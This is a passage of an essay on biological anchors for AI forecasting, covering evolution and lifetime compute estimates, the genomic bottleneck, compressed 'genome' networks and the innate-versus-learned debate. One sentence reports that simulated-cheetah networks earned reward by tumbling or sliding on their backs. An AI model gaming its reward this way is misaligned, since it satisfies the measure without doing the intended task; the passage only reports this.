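Ege Erdil, another of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, avoided the question of what to simulate by starting from energy. The Earth has a budget of about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy that rises with temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the budget would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then reduced this for four reasons:

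- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that.
- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems miss the theoretical limit by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
- All but a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes to things other than evolution.

Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years, although the same corrections allow anything from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶.

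Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body or the human brain, which gave them upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's estimate for nervous systems alone is higher than both bounds, so at least one of the figures must be wrong, but a factor of two or five is well within the error of every figure here. Rerunning evolution could also take more computation than these bounds allow, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge.

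A rerun might also fail. If our planet was unusually lucky, engineers would have to search for longer than evolution did here. Erdil put the correction for this observation selection effect at up to a factor of a million, which would raise the evolution anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷. But no correction might be needed if every ability that matters arose within the last 10 million years, because a very improbable step is unlikely to have happened in so short a time.

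However, engineers could search much more efficiently than nature did. They can score candidates on reasoning instead of waiting to see which ones leave descendants. They can also end a test once the result is clear and stop producing mutations that are always fatal. Natural populations grow as large as their food and space allow, which may be far larger than the search needed. Shulman and Bostrom say these efficiencies could shrink the search by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, "for aught we know".

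Reducing 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10³⁶, which is far beyond any computer. Reducing it by 25 orders leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, which a single chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would finish in half a minute. An estimate that allows for both results puts hardly any limit on how much computation engineers will need.

Engineers now train large networks with gradient descent rather than anything like natural selection. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then adjusts all the parameters together. A network with a billion parameters gets a billion separate corrections from each training step, and a step takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Natural selection, by contrast, uses little information beyond how many offspring an animal leaves.

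### The cost of one upbringing

Cotra's *lifetime anchor* leaves out evolution altogether and sets the computation needed for training equal to that of one human brain growing up. She allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for an intelligent person to reach peak productivity, and assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

10⁹ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate is weakest in its figure for the brain's speed. Replacing that figure with Lloyd and Reilly's various counts gives answers from about 10²¹ to 10²⁸.

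The two anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude because they are based on different starting points. The lifetime anchor applies if engineers can start with something as good as a newborn's brain, with its learning rules and inborn biases already in place. The evolution anchor is the computation needed to find all of that from nothing, using a search no better than nature's.

Cotra did not think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. Artificial networks already learned from far more experience than any person has. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 100 lifetimes of reading for a person. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with some grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language, which a network has to learn. Manufactured things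 also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts.

For these reasons she multiplied the figure by about 1,000, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She then raised it to 10²⁸ because training runs that used less computation had not produced transformative AI. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. She gave most of the remaining weight to estimates based on the size of artificial networks.

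### Set against real training runs

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one user interprets this to mean that the largest models could have taken more, and supposes that one of them took 3 × 10²⁶.

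| Quantity | FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 1/100 |
| Lifetime anchor after Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁸ | 100 |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's replay, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Erdil's energy estimate | 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁹ |

The evolution anchor is about 10¹⁵ times as large as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the ratio of 32 million years to one second. In 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, Epoch AI put the gap at 17 orders of magnitude. Four years of very heavy spending have narrowed it by less than two orders of magnitude.

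Evolution's total includes all its failures, so comparing it with one successful run may be unfair, but even a much broader count leaves a gap of more than ten orders of magnitude. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that all the world's digital processors together perform 10²⁰ to 10²² operations a second. If they had all done nothing but AI research for ten years, they would have performed at most 3 × 10³⁰ operations. A million researchers thinking for those ten years, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would add another 3 × 10²⁹.

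The people who built today's models therefore cannot have repeated evolution's search, unless the estimates of how much computation it took are more than ten billion times too high. So matching human performance does not require 10⁴¹ FLOP, at least for the mathematics, programming and writing that the models can already do.

The models learned from human text, so the gap doesn't show that evolution's work was unnecessary. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had used a full 10²⁴ FLOP, all of human thought would have taken 10³⁵ FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. But each of those brains started with what evolution had already found, and the models may have learned some of it from the text.

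The 15 orders of magnitude would be the distance left to go only if machines had to match evolution's total and every operation produced the same amount of progress. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, whereas Cotra had assumed about 30%.

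Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as one about 700 times larger in 2020, or 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is more than her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, but still 12 orders of magnitude less than her evolution anchor.

### Requirement, ceiling or irrelevance

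Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search if they can use its results, which now exist in genomes, in living brains and, perhaps, in what people write. Sceptics can reply that nothing else has ever produced a mind from scratch, but this shows only that the search had to happen once. To show that it must be repeated, they would have to name something evolution found that engineers can neither take from these sources nor discover with less searching.

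Ahuja and Schmidt describe the evolution anchor as a "soft upper bound". On this view, engineers with 10⁴¹ FLOP and no better idea could rerun natural selection, and they should be at least as efficient as nature. The animals' environment, the possibility of bad luck, and the order in which things have to happen all weaken this bound. In Shulman and Bostrom's one-year replay, a 32-year upbringing would last one second. A neuron's pulse, which takes about a millisecond, would have to finish in a trillionth of a second, roughly a three-hundredth of one tick of a 3-gigahertz chip. More chips would not help, because an animal cannot breed before it has grown up. Even at one tick per pulse, the replay would take more than three centuries.

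So the bound holds in practice only if engineers can shorten the search, which the two sides disagree about. The available savings make a shorter search likely, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is a reasonable, if very loose, upper bound.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would discard the biological anchors completely. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that progress depends on new kinds of algorithm that nobody can foresee, so the amount of computation the old ones need is no guide. If the goal is to match the brain's performance, the training runs of 2026 largely support him on the evolution anchor, because building those models didn't require knowing how much computation evolution had done.

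An engineer who wants to copy what we are born with can't easily dismiss evolution's search, because its results are exactly what has to be copied. But the amount of searching it takes to find something is a poor guide to its size. A thief might try a million combinations to open a safe, but the one that works is only six digits long. Evolution may have used 10⁴¹ operations or far more, yet nearly everything it passes on to a newborn has to fit into the genome's 750 megabytes.

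## How much of a brain the genome can specify

The genome's 750 megabytes are 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador compares this with the length of a complete list of the human brain's connections. He uses round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. For each synapse, the list has to pick out one target from 10¹¹ neurons. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so this takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits:

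10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 460 terabytes, or roughly 620,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador writes that the genome is "at least six orders of magnitude too small", which is a slight overstatement, since six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. He calls the resulting limit on inherited wiring the *genomic bottleneck*.

The gap remains large even if the assumptions change. If each neuron connected to only 1,000 of the million cells nearest to it, and the list could give those targets in any order, each synapse would need only about 11 bits. The list would still be about 190,000 times too long for the human genome. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times as long as ours, is about 15,000 times too small for Zador's list.

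The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections takes nine bits per synapse, or about 8 kilobytes in all. Its genome holds about 25 megabytes, roughly 3,000 times as much. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if the genome did specify every connection. Our genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but our brains have some 14 billion times as many synapses. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, a genome as long as ours could list the connections of about 330,000 neurons at most, a little over twice as many as a fruit fly's brain has.

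### Rules instead of lists

A genome that cannot list a brain's connections has to carry rules for growing them. A rule can be far shorter than the network it produces. If each neuron in a square grid of a million sends a connection to its four nearest neighbours, there are almost four million connections, and a list of them would take about 10 megabytes at 20 bits each. The rule fits in one sentence, which would also work for a billion neurons.

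Zador admits that such a grid would not do anything very interesting, but real nervous systems follow richer wiring rules. Growing nerve fibres find their destinations partly by detecting molecules on the surfaces of other cells, so a genome can connect whole classes of neurons by giving them matching markers. It can also reuse one design many times, and neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of a single basic circuit.

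Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that copies of a standard circuit cannot by themselves explain how a spider can build a web or why a rat fears the smell of foxes. Something in the inherited rules has to produce these specialised skills, so the team tested whether a short set of rules could generate a network that was already good at a particular task.

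### Growing a large network from a small one

The study used two artificial networks. The large one, called the p-network after "phenotype" (the organism that a genome produces), does the task. The small one, the g-network, represents the genome and only supplies the large one's connection strengths.

Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, ten of them in the simplest case, which represent the molecular markers on a real cell. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as its input and gives the strength of the connection between them as its output. Running it once for every pair fills in the whole p-network. The team found a good g-network as follows:

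1. They gave the p-network random connection strengths and trained it briefly on the task.
2. They trained the g-network to reproduce those new strengths as closely as its small size allowed.
3. They replaced the p-network's strengths with the g-network's approximation of them.
4. They trained the p-network again from there, and went through the cycle 500 times.

Finally, they generated a p-network from the g-network and tested it on new examples before training it further. One task was to recognise handwritten digits, and another was to sort small colour pictures into ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Guessing would score 10% on either.

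| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Score before training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Pictures | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Pictures | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

The smallest "genome" for digits had only 613 parameters. When the team shuffled the generated strengths among the connections, the score fell to 10%, so the g-network had captured which connections should be strong, not just the right mix of strong and weak ones.

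On the video game BeamRider, a p-network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well on its first attempts as a fully trained one, even when its parameters had been compressed about 3,500-fold. The team also trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run. Ordinary networks often earned their reward by making the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, while networks from a g-network made it run normally from the start. When the team made gravity 50% stronger, both kinds did badly at first, but those from a g-network recovered much faster.

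Zador had suggested in 2019 that a small genome might have this kind of advantage, illustrating this with a number puzzle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a formula with five adjustable numbers can fit all four terms exactly and then give 42. A straight line that fits them has only two adjustable numbers and has to give 10. Similarly, a small genome has no room for details specific to one situation, so what it passes on is more likely to work in another.

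The tests on new tasks support this only in part. When a g-network trained on digits generated a p-network, that p-network learned to recognise clothes a little more slowly than one with random strengths. Transfer from the pictures to photographs of house numbers worked much better. Copying a fully trained network reduced the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and a g-network with 92 times fewer parameters did equally well. With only the first layer transferred, the g-network's version reached 50% after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch, probably because those layers were specialised for the original pictures.

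Compression also did not make the networks learn faster. On the pictures, they started with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that score by training. The g-network therefore models inherited skill, and the experiment offers little evidence about how a genome could encode a better way of learning.

The compression ratios are also far below the human brain's 620,000. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks could be compressed more, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But their argument is about the smallest g-network that could tell the neurons apart, and it doesn't show that a network that small could encode a brain's abilities.

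The team acknowledges that the method also has an advantage that evolution lacks. What the p-network learns in each cycle goes straight into the g-network, whereas an animal's genome does not record what the animal has learned. The experiment shows that short recipes for skilled networks exist, but not how hard they would be for evolution to find.

### Later experiments

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained a g-network directly on a task, without first training it to imitate a larger network. They built a memory network from a chain of modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, then the last three, and so on, with a new module for each extra digit.

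All the modules have the same internal wiring, and the g-network supplies the links between them. A chain that can handle 40 digits has 38 links. With 80 neurons in each module, training those links directly means training 243,200 connection strengths, whereas the g-network hardly changed in size as the chain grew. In chains of smaller modules, the generated links also withstood random changes better than directly trained ones. But the results depended on the g-network's random starting values, and some g-networks took much longer than others to start improving.

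Other work is closer to biological growth. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. Only 65 random networks were competent, however, and the random networks' connection strengths followed a different distribution, which may explain some of the difference. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), a compact generator produces wiring that changes as the network matures, while task performance stays high.

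That generator uses HyperNEAT, an older method in which simulated evolution shapes a small network that sets each connection according to the positions of the two neurons it joins. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview with Cotra, host Daniel Filan called HyperNEAT one of his favourite ideas but thought it almost certainly didn't work. The newer experiments are a reason to be less pessimistic about compact recipes, although none of them is close to the scale of a brain.

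### Whether a short recipe is easy to find

In 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he estimated that the genome would shrink to about 50 million bytes without its repetitions. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. Engineers routinely write programs that long, so his estimate might suggest that they could write this one.

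But a short program can be extremely hard to find. A common kind of encryption key is only 16 bytes long, yet a computer that tried 10¹⁵ keys a second would need about ten million billion years to try them all. Zador's example of a simple rule with an interesting result has the same difficulty. It is an instruction to find the best possible Go-playing network using only the game's rules, and it is short because it leaves all the searching to whoever carries it out.

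Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment shows the same thing on a small scale. An ordinary network learned to read digits in about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million image presentations. The search for a g-network used 10,000 images in each of 500 cycles, or 5 million presentations, not counting the training of the g-network itself. The g-network was hundreds of times smaller than the ordinary network, but finding it took at least four times as many presentations.

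A defender of Kurzweil can reply that a search for a brain's recipe can proceed by small improvements, because a brain that is almost right may work quite well, whereas a key that is almost right opens nothing. Many different recipes would presumably work, too. Both points are fair, and evolution's success supports them. They make the search easier than blind guessing, but we don't know how much easier, and the length of the recipe doesn't help us estimate it.

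Cotra told AXRP that early forecasters, including Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, expected human-level AI to arrive roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, and so underestimated how hard it would be to find the program to run on it.

### What the genome leaves to the cell

The biologist P. Z. Myers also attacked Kurzweil's premise. In the Gizmodo article, he says the brain's design is not in the genome, which contains only "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". The brain takes shape as cells respond to each other and their surroundings. According to The NESS (2010), a sceptics' blog, Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, only to use the genome's size as a limit on how complex that design could be. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) replied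 that the genome is just a seed, and that later interactions add more and more information.

Interactions between cells add no information when they follow fixed laws. The outcome may be very intricate, but the starting conditions and the laws already determine it, just as one sentence can determine the four million connections of a grid. Chance does add information, because molecules move at random, and even genetically identical animals in the same conditions develop differently. But a machine doesn't need to reproduce those accidents, since an animal with different ones would function about as well. The only extra information an animal needs comes from its environment. So Kurzweil's limit holds for the inborn design, provided it also allows for everything in the cell that turns DNA into a brain.

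Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, give a more exact account of how the cell does this. They propose that the genome is a compressed *generative model*, a term from machine learning, rather than a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the finished building, and a blueprint shows what to build but not how. An example of a generative model is an autoencoder, a network that can be trained to compress pictures of horses through a narrow middle layer and then rebuild them. The middle layer is too small to store the pictures, so it comes to represent what horses have in common. The second half of the network can then produce pictures of new horses.

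In Mitchell and Cheney's analogy, evolution does the compressing, the genome is the narrow layer, and the embryo's cells do the rebuilding. The rebuilding is partly random, so one genome can produce slightly different brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the g-network that also produces varied results, because it gives each connection a range of likely strengths and draws one at random.

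If the analogy is right, no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the brain. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits. This makes it doubtful that half the genome can be assigned to the brain, as Kurzweil does, but his argument could still hold, because even the whole genome contains less than a gigabyte of data.

The more serious problem for engineers is that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A fertilised egg already contains proteins that read some of it, and as cells divide they build new machinery to read other parts. The genome doesn't need to encode the physics that folds proteins and shapes tissues. Mitchell and Cheney leave open how much that physics contributes to development.

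An engineer could simulate the embryo from the real genome, which biologists have already sequenced. The complete recipe might still be fairly short, because the laws of physics take little space to write down and the mother's genome encoded the egg's proteins. Running it would be difficult because nobody knows enough to simulate the chemistry of a growing animal in full, and the computation would be enormous.

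The engineer could instead replace the embryo with something that takes much less computation, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their g-network, which needs only a small calculation for each connection. But such a system couldn't use human DNA as input, so the engineer would have to search for a new recipe that suited it. Because the genome is small, a short recipe plausibly exists, but the genome's contents give little help in finding it.

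A structural copy of a brain has to include whatever the animal has learned from its environment, so the size of the genome doesn't limit how much there is to copy. A copy of only what is inborn could leave that knowledge out and learn about its own surroundings, as long as its experience was as informative as the animal's.

### The genome anchor

Cotra based a forecast on the genome's small size. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, her *genome anchor* assumes a machine that performs about as many operations per second as a human brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. That is about 750 million parameters, less than half a percent of GPT-3's 175 billion.

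Training such a machine would partly resemble evolution, which can test a change to a genome only through the life of the animal that grows from it. Cotra therefore assumed that each trial would take the equivalent of years of experience. But she assumed that engineers could search about as efficiently as they do when training ordinary networks, and far more efficiently than natural selection does. Her median estimate for the training was about 10³³ FLOP.

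The estimate of 10³³ FLOP is enough for a billion human upbringings at 10²⁴ FLOP each, and is ten million times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra told AXRP that the anchor is conceptually halfway between writing down a baby's learning algorithm, as the lifetime anchor assumes, and repeating all of evolution's search. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate is also about halfway between her figures for those two, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. So even someone who accepts that there is less than a gigabyte to find can conclude that finding it would take far too much computation.

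Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%. She said that engineers did not build models like that, and that similar attempts, such as automated searches for better network designs, did not seem to have worked very well.

Her estimate also depends heavily on how long each trial must last. If three hours of experience were enough instead of three years, the computation required would fall almost ten-thousandfold, to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Engineers usually test changes to a training method on small models and extrapolate, which suggests that 10³³ is too high. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that human-level AI probably would not need to learn from tasks that last years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter ones. But a short trial could miss an ability that appears only after a long childhood.

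The makers of 2026's language models train the parameters directly instead of generating them from a compact recipe, so these models don't test the genome anchor. Their success makes it less likely that matching human performance requires such a recipe, but it provides no estimate of how much computation finding one would take.

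## Which abilities are inborn and which are learned

A genome can carry a recipe for a brain that already has many skills at birth, or for one that can do little at birth except learn. Anyone who wants to copy the inborn endowment has to know which kind of recipe animals have, and researchers disagree about it. Some of the disagreement is about the word "innate". People who call an ability innate can mean any of four things:

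- The animal has it at birth.
- The animal did not learn it.
- The animal's genes specify it.
- The animal has a built-in bias that makes it quick to learn.

An ability can be innate in one sense and not in another. The drives that appear at puberty are largely unlearned but absent at birth. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, imagines a bird whose brain can judge how good a song sounds but contains no instructions for singing one. Each bird would have to learn the song by practising until it got it right, but every bird of the species would end up with much the same song, so the genes would still specify it.

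The most useful meaning of "inborn" for engineers is "unlearned", because they have to build in any ability an animal has without learning it. A tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others is better called an inductive bias, and engineers may have to build that in too.

### Inherited scaffolds

Zador argues that in many cases evolution provides a basic structure and experience fills in the details. One example is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus (a region important for memory) that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When young rats first leave the nest and explore an open space, a map made of these cells emerges. The tendency to form maps is innate, but genes don't specify which cell fires where. Rats learn that from experience, and they form a new map whenever they enter new surroundings.

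Face recognition seems to work in a similar way. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. People have a patch of cortex that responds selectively to faces, and damage to it permanently impairs face recognition. But which faces a person recognises depends on whom they have met.

Zador suggests that inborn circuits for faces provide the scaffold here, but the monkeys' preference doesn't show where those circuits are. In an essay in *Asterisk*, the researcher Adam Marblestone points out that the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the brainstem, picks out faces using fixed cues. That could be enough to keep a baby looking at faces, and a cortex with no inborn knowledge of them could then learn from what the baby sees.

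### The case for a large endowment

Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, some with longer and more complex tunnels than others. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents, which is good evidence that genes determine the design. But the experiment doesn't show how much the mice learn along the way. They might learn to dig the burrow by practice if they inherit a sense of what a finished one should be like, as Byrnes's bird does for song.

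How quickly an ability appears after birth is better evidence against learning. A colt that walks three hours after birth has had about 10,000 seconds to practise, and spiders can hunt from birth. Even a learning algorithm much better than any that engineers have would have little experience to learn from.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect inborn skill. Suppose that species X achieves 98% of its adult performance at birth, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If they are otherwise alike, X will outcompete Y, because it can breed sooner and more of its young survive the first month. If the slower start kills one in ten of the young that Y would otherwise have raised in each generation, Y's numbers relative to X's will fall to 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of their starting level after 50 generations.

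Evolution favors learning over instinct when learning leads to better adult performance. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. We should therefore expect inborn solutions to problems that stay the same for many generations, such as fleeing and mating, but this gives no reason to expect an inborn talent for algebra. The argument also assumes that an inborn skill can pass through the genomic bottleneck.

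Some psychologists think that people are born with some knowledge about the world. Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard argues that people see objects as they do because of innate systems for representing and tracking them, part of what she calls "core knowledge". One test of this idea is whether young babies have object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Jean Piaget, a pioneer of child psychology, found that babies younger than eight or nine months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they lack it. Later researchers found signs of it in the first few months by using easier reaching tasks and measuring how long babies looked at events.

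But a three-month-old baby has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, as Byrnes points out. To rule out learning, an experimenter has to control everything the subject has ever seen, which is possible with chickens but not with children.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone with a virtual object on a display. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and try to stay near it, a process called imprinting. In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with an object that never passed behind anything. They then saw it disappear behind one of two virtual screens and stay hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight spent significantly more time near the screen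 hiding the object.

In a harder version, one of the screens slid in front of the object and then carried it, still hidden, back to one side. Seven of the eight chicks passed that test as well.

In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a normal world and four in an impossible one, where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The four chicks there saw this thousands of times. In the tests, the object stayed hidden, and all eight chicks looked for it behind the screen where it had gone. Those from the impossible world had apparently learned nothing from the pattern they had seen.

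Four chicks is a very small group, although the team recorded many trials for each. The second result also has a simpler possible explanation, because a chick could pass by going to where the object vanished. The sliding screen in the first experiment makes that explanation less likely, because the object vanished in the middle of the room. But even there, a chick could succeed by following whichever screen had covered the object.

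The study also does not show that object permanence is unlearned. The chicks had watched an object move smoothly for four days, and earlier work found that chicks develop impaired object permanence if they grow up with objects that visibly jump about. Wood and colleagues also suspect that some learning happens before hatching. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. A young visual system could learn from these waves to expect continuity. If the window for such learning then closed, the chick would hatch with a learned expectation that later evidence would do little to change.

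### Learning from scratch

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and has to learn everything it does. He calls this part the *learning subsystem*. It includes the cortex and the striatum beneath it (together about 80% of the brain) and the cerebellum (about 10%). The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. It works from birth, runs reflexes and sets the drives and rewards that guide the learning.

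Byrnes says a brain region "learns from scratch" if its outputs help the animal no more often than chance until it has learned something. An artificial network that starts with random connection strengths also performs at chance until it learns. The learning subsystem is not a blank slate, because it inherits its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns. The cortex could contain 50,000 different learning algorithms and still fit his definition.

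Byrnes's 90% is therefore a measure of tissue, and most of the inborn knowledge could be in the other 10%. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. The colt's walking and the monkeys' interest in faces might likewise depend on the steering subsystem. Byrnes is right to criticise Zador for discussing innateness as if the whole brain were alike. Zador's examples show that animals inherit a lot of skill, but few show that this skill is in the cortex.

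Evidence from newborns could settle which abilities are inborn, but it is hard to interpret. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who wrote in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think developmental psychologists often credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. It can also be unclear what the behaviour is. Two respected books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating.

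Another argument rests on *cortical uniformity*, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. Adults use different parts of it for vision, language and planning. If the algorithm is the same throughout, the differences must come mostly from what each part has learned. Artificial networks show that one design can learn such different abilities, since engineers can train it to produce text, images, music or the movements of a robot.

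Byrnes's third argument is about granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations before passing them on. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. He thinks each cell receives a random selection of nearby signals, partly because similar cells are wired differently even in genetically identical fruit flies. If so, the cells downstream must learn what the mixed signals mean before they can use them. The argument is strong for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where only some areas have granule cells.

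Byrnes's confidence comes mostly from having spent years assuming that the hypothesis is true and repeatedly finding satisfying explanations for facts about the brain. That should persuade other people less than it persuades him, because nobody has mapped most of the drives or identified the learning rules, and a theory with so many unknown parts can fit a wide range of facts.

### How a fixed drive could attach to a learned concept

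If the drives are fixed and the concepts are learned, something has to connect them. Marblestone's example is making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, and the shame would come largely from the steering subsystem. But evolution could not have put the concept "admired scientist" in that subsystem, and no gene can specify which neurons in his cortex will come to represent it.

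Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called *Thought Assessors*, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering subsystem. For laughter, it would work roughly like this:

1. A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when it detects slight danger and general safety together, as when somebody tickles a baby.
2. The Thought Assessor for laughter receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and produces a prediction of whether the laughter signal is about to come.
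3. When the prediction is wrong, the connections change. Inputs that help to predict laughter become stronger, and the rest fade.
4. The cortex develops more abstract concepts, and some of these turn out to predict laughter too. Eventually a joke can set off the response without any tickling.

The simplest learning rule with this effect is a standard one in machine learning:

change in a connection = learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal) × activity of the input

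The rule leaves silent inputs unchanged and makes no changes once the predictions are right. The genome has to specify only the signal and the rule, not where a concept will be.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict goosebumps, crying or fleeing. Fruit flies have something similar on a small scale. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of conditions and send signals to separate compartments of the *mushroom body*, the fly's centre for learning associations.

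Songbirds show that a brain can use an elaborate calculation to generate a training signal. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so the song stops changing.

These findings make the proposal plausible, but none of them tests it. Marblestone, who supports the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Social emotions are the hardest case because a Thought Assessor can only learn to predict a signal that the steering subsystem already produces under some conditions. For shame, unlike laughter, nobody has identified those conditions.

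### What the cell atlases found

Since 2023, several teams have published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort cells into types by the genes active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results. The greatest diversity of neurons is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions, where most small clusters of neurons have types of their own. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types of cell, as do different parts of the cerebellum. Neuroscientists had expected the greatest variety in the cortex, because they regarded it as the seat of higher thought, and one estimate was that it had as many as 1,000 types of neuron.

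Chen and Macosko describe the difference with two power laws, in which the number of neuron types in a region grows in proportion to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. In the learning subsystem, the exponent is well below 1 (sublinear scaling), so the number of types grows much more slowly than the number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.2, for instance, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types. In the steering subsystem, the exponent is above 1 (superlinear scaling), so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. With an exponent of 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 16 times as many types.

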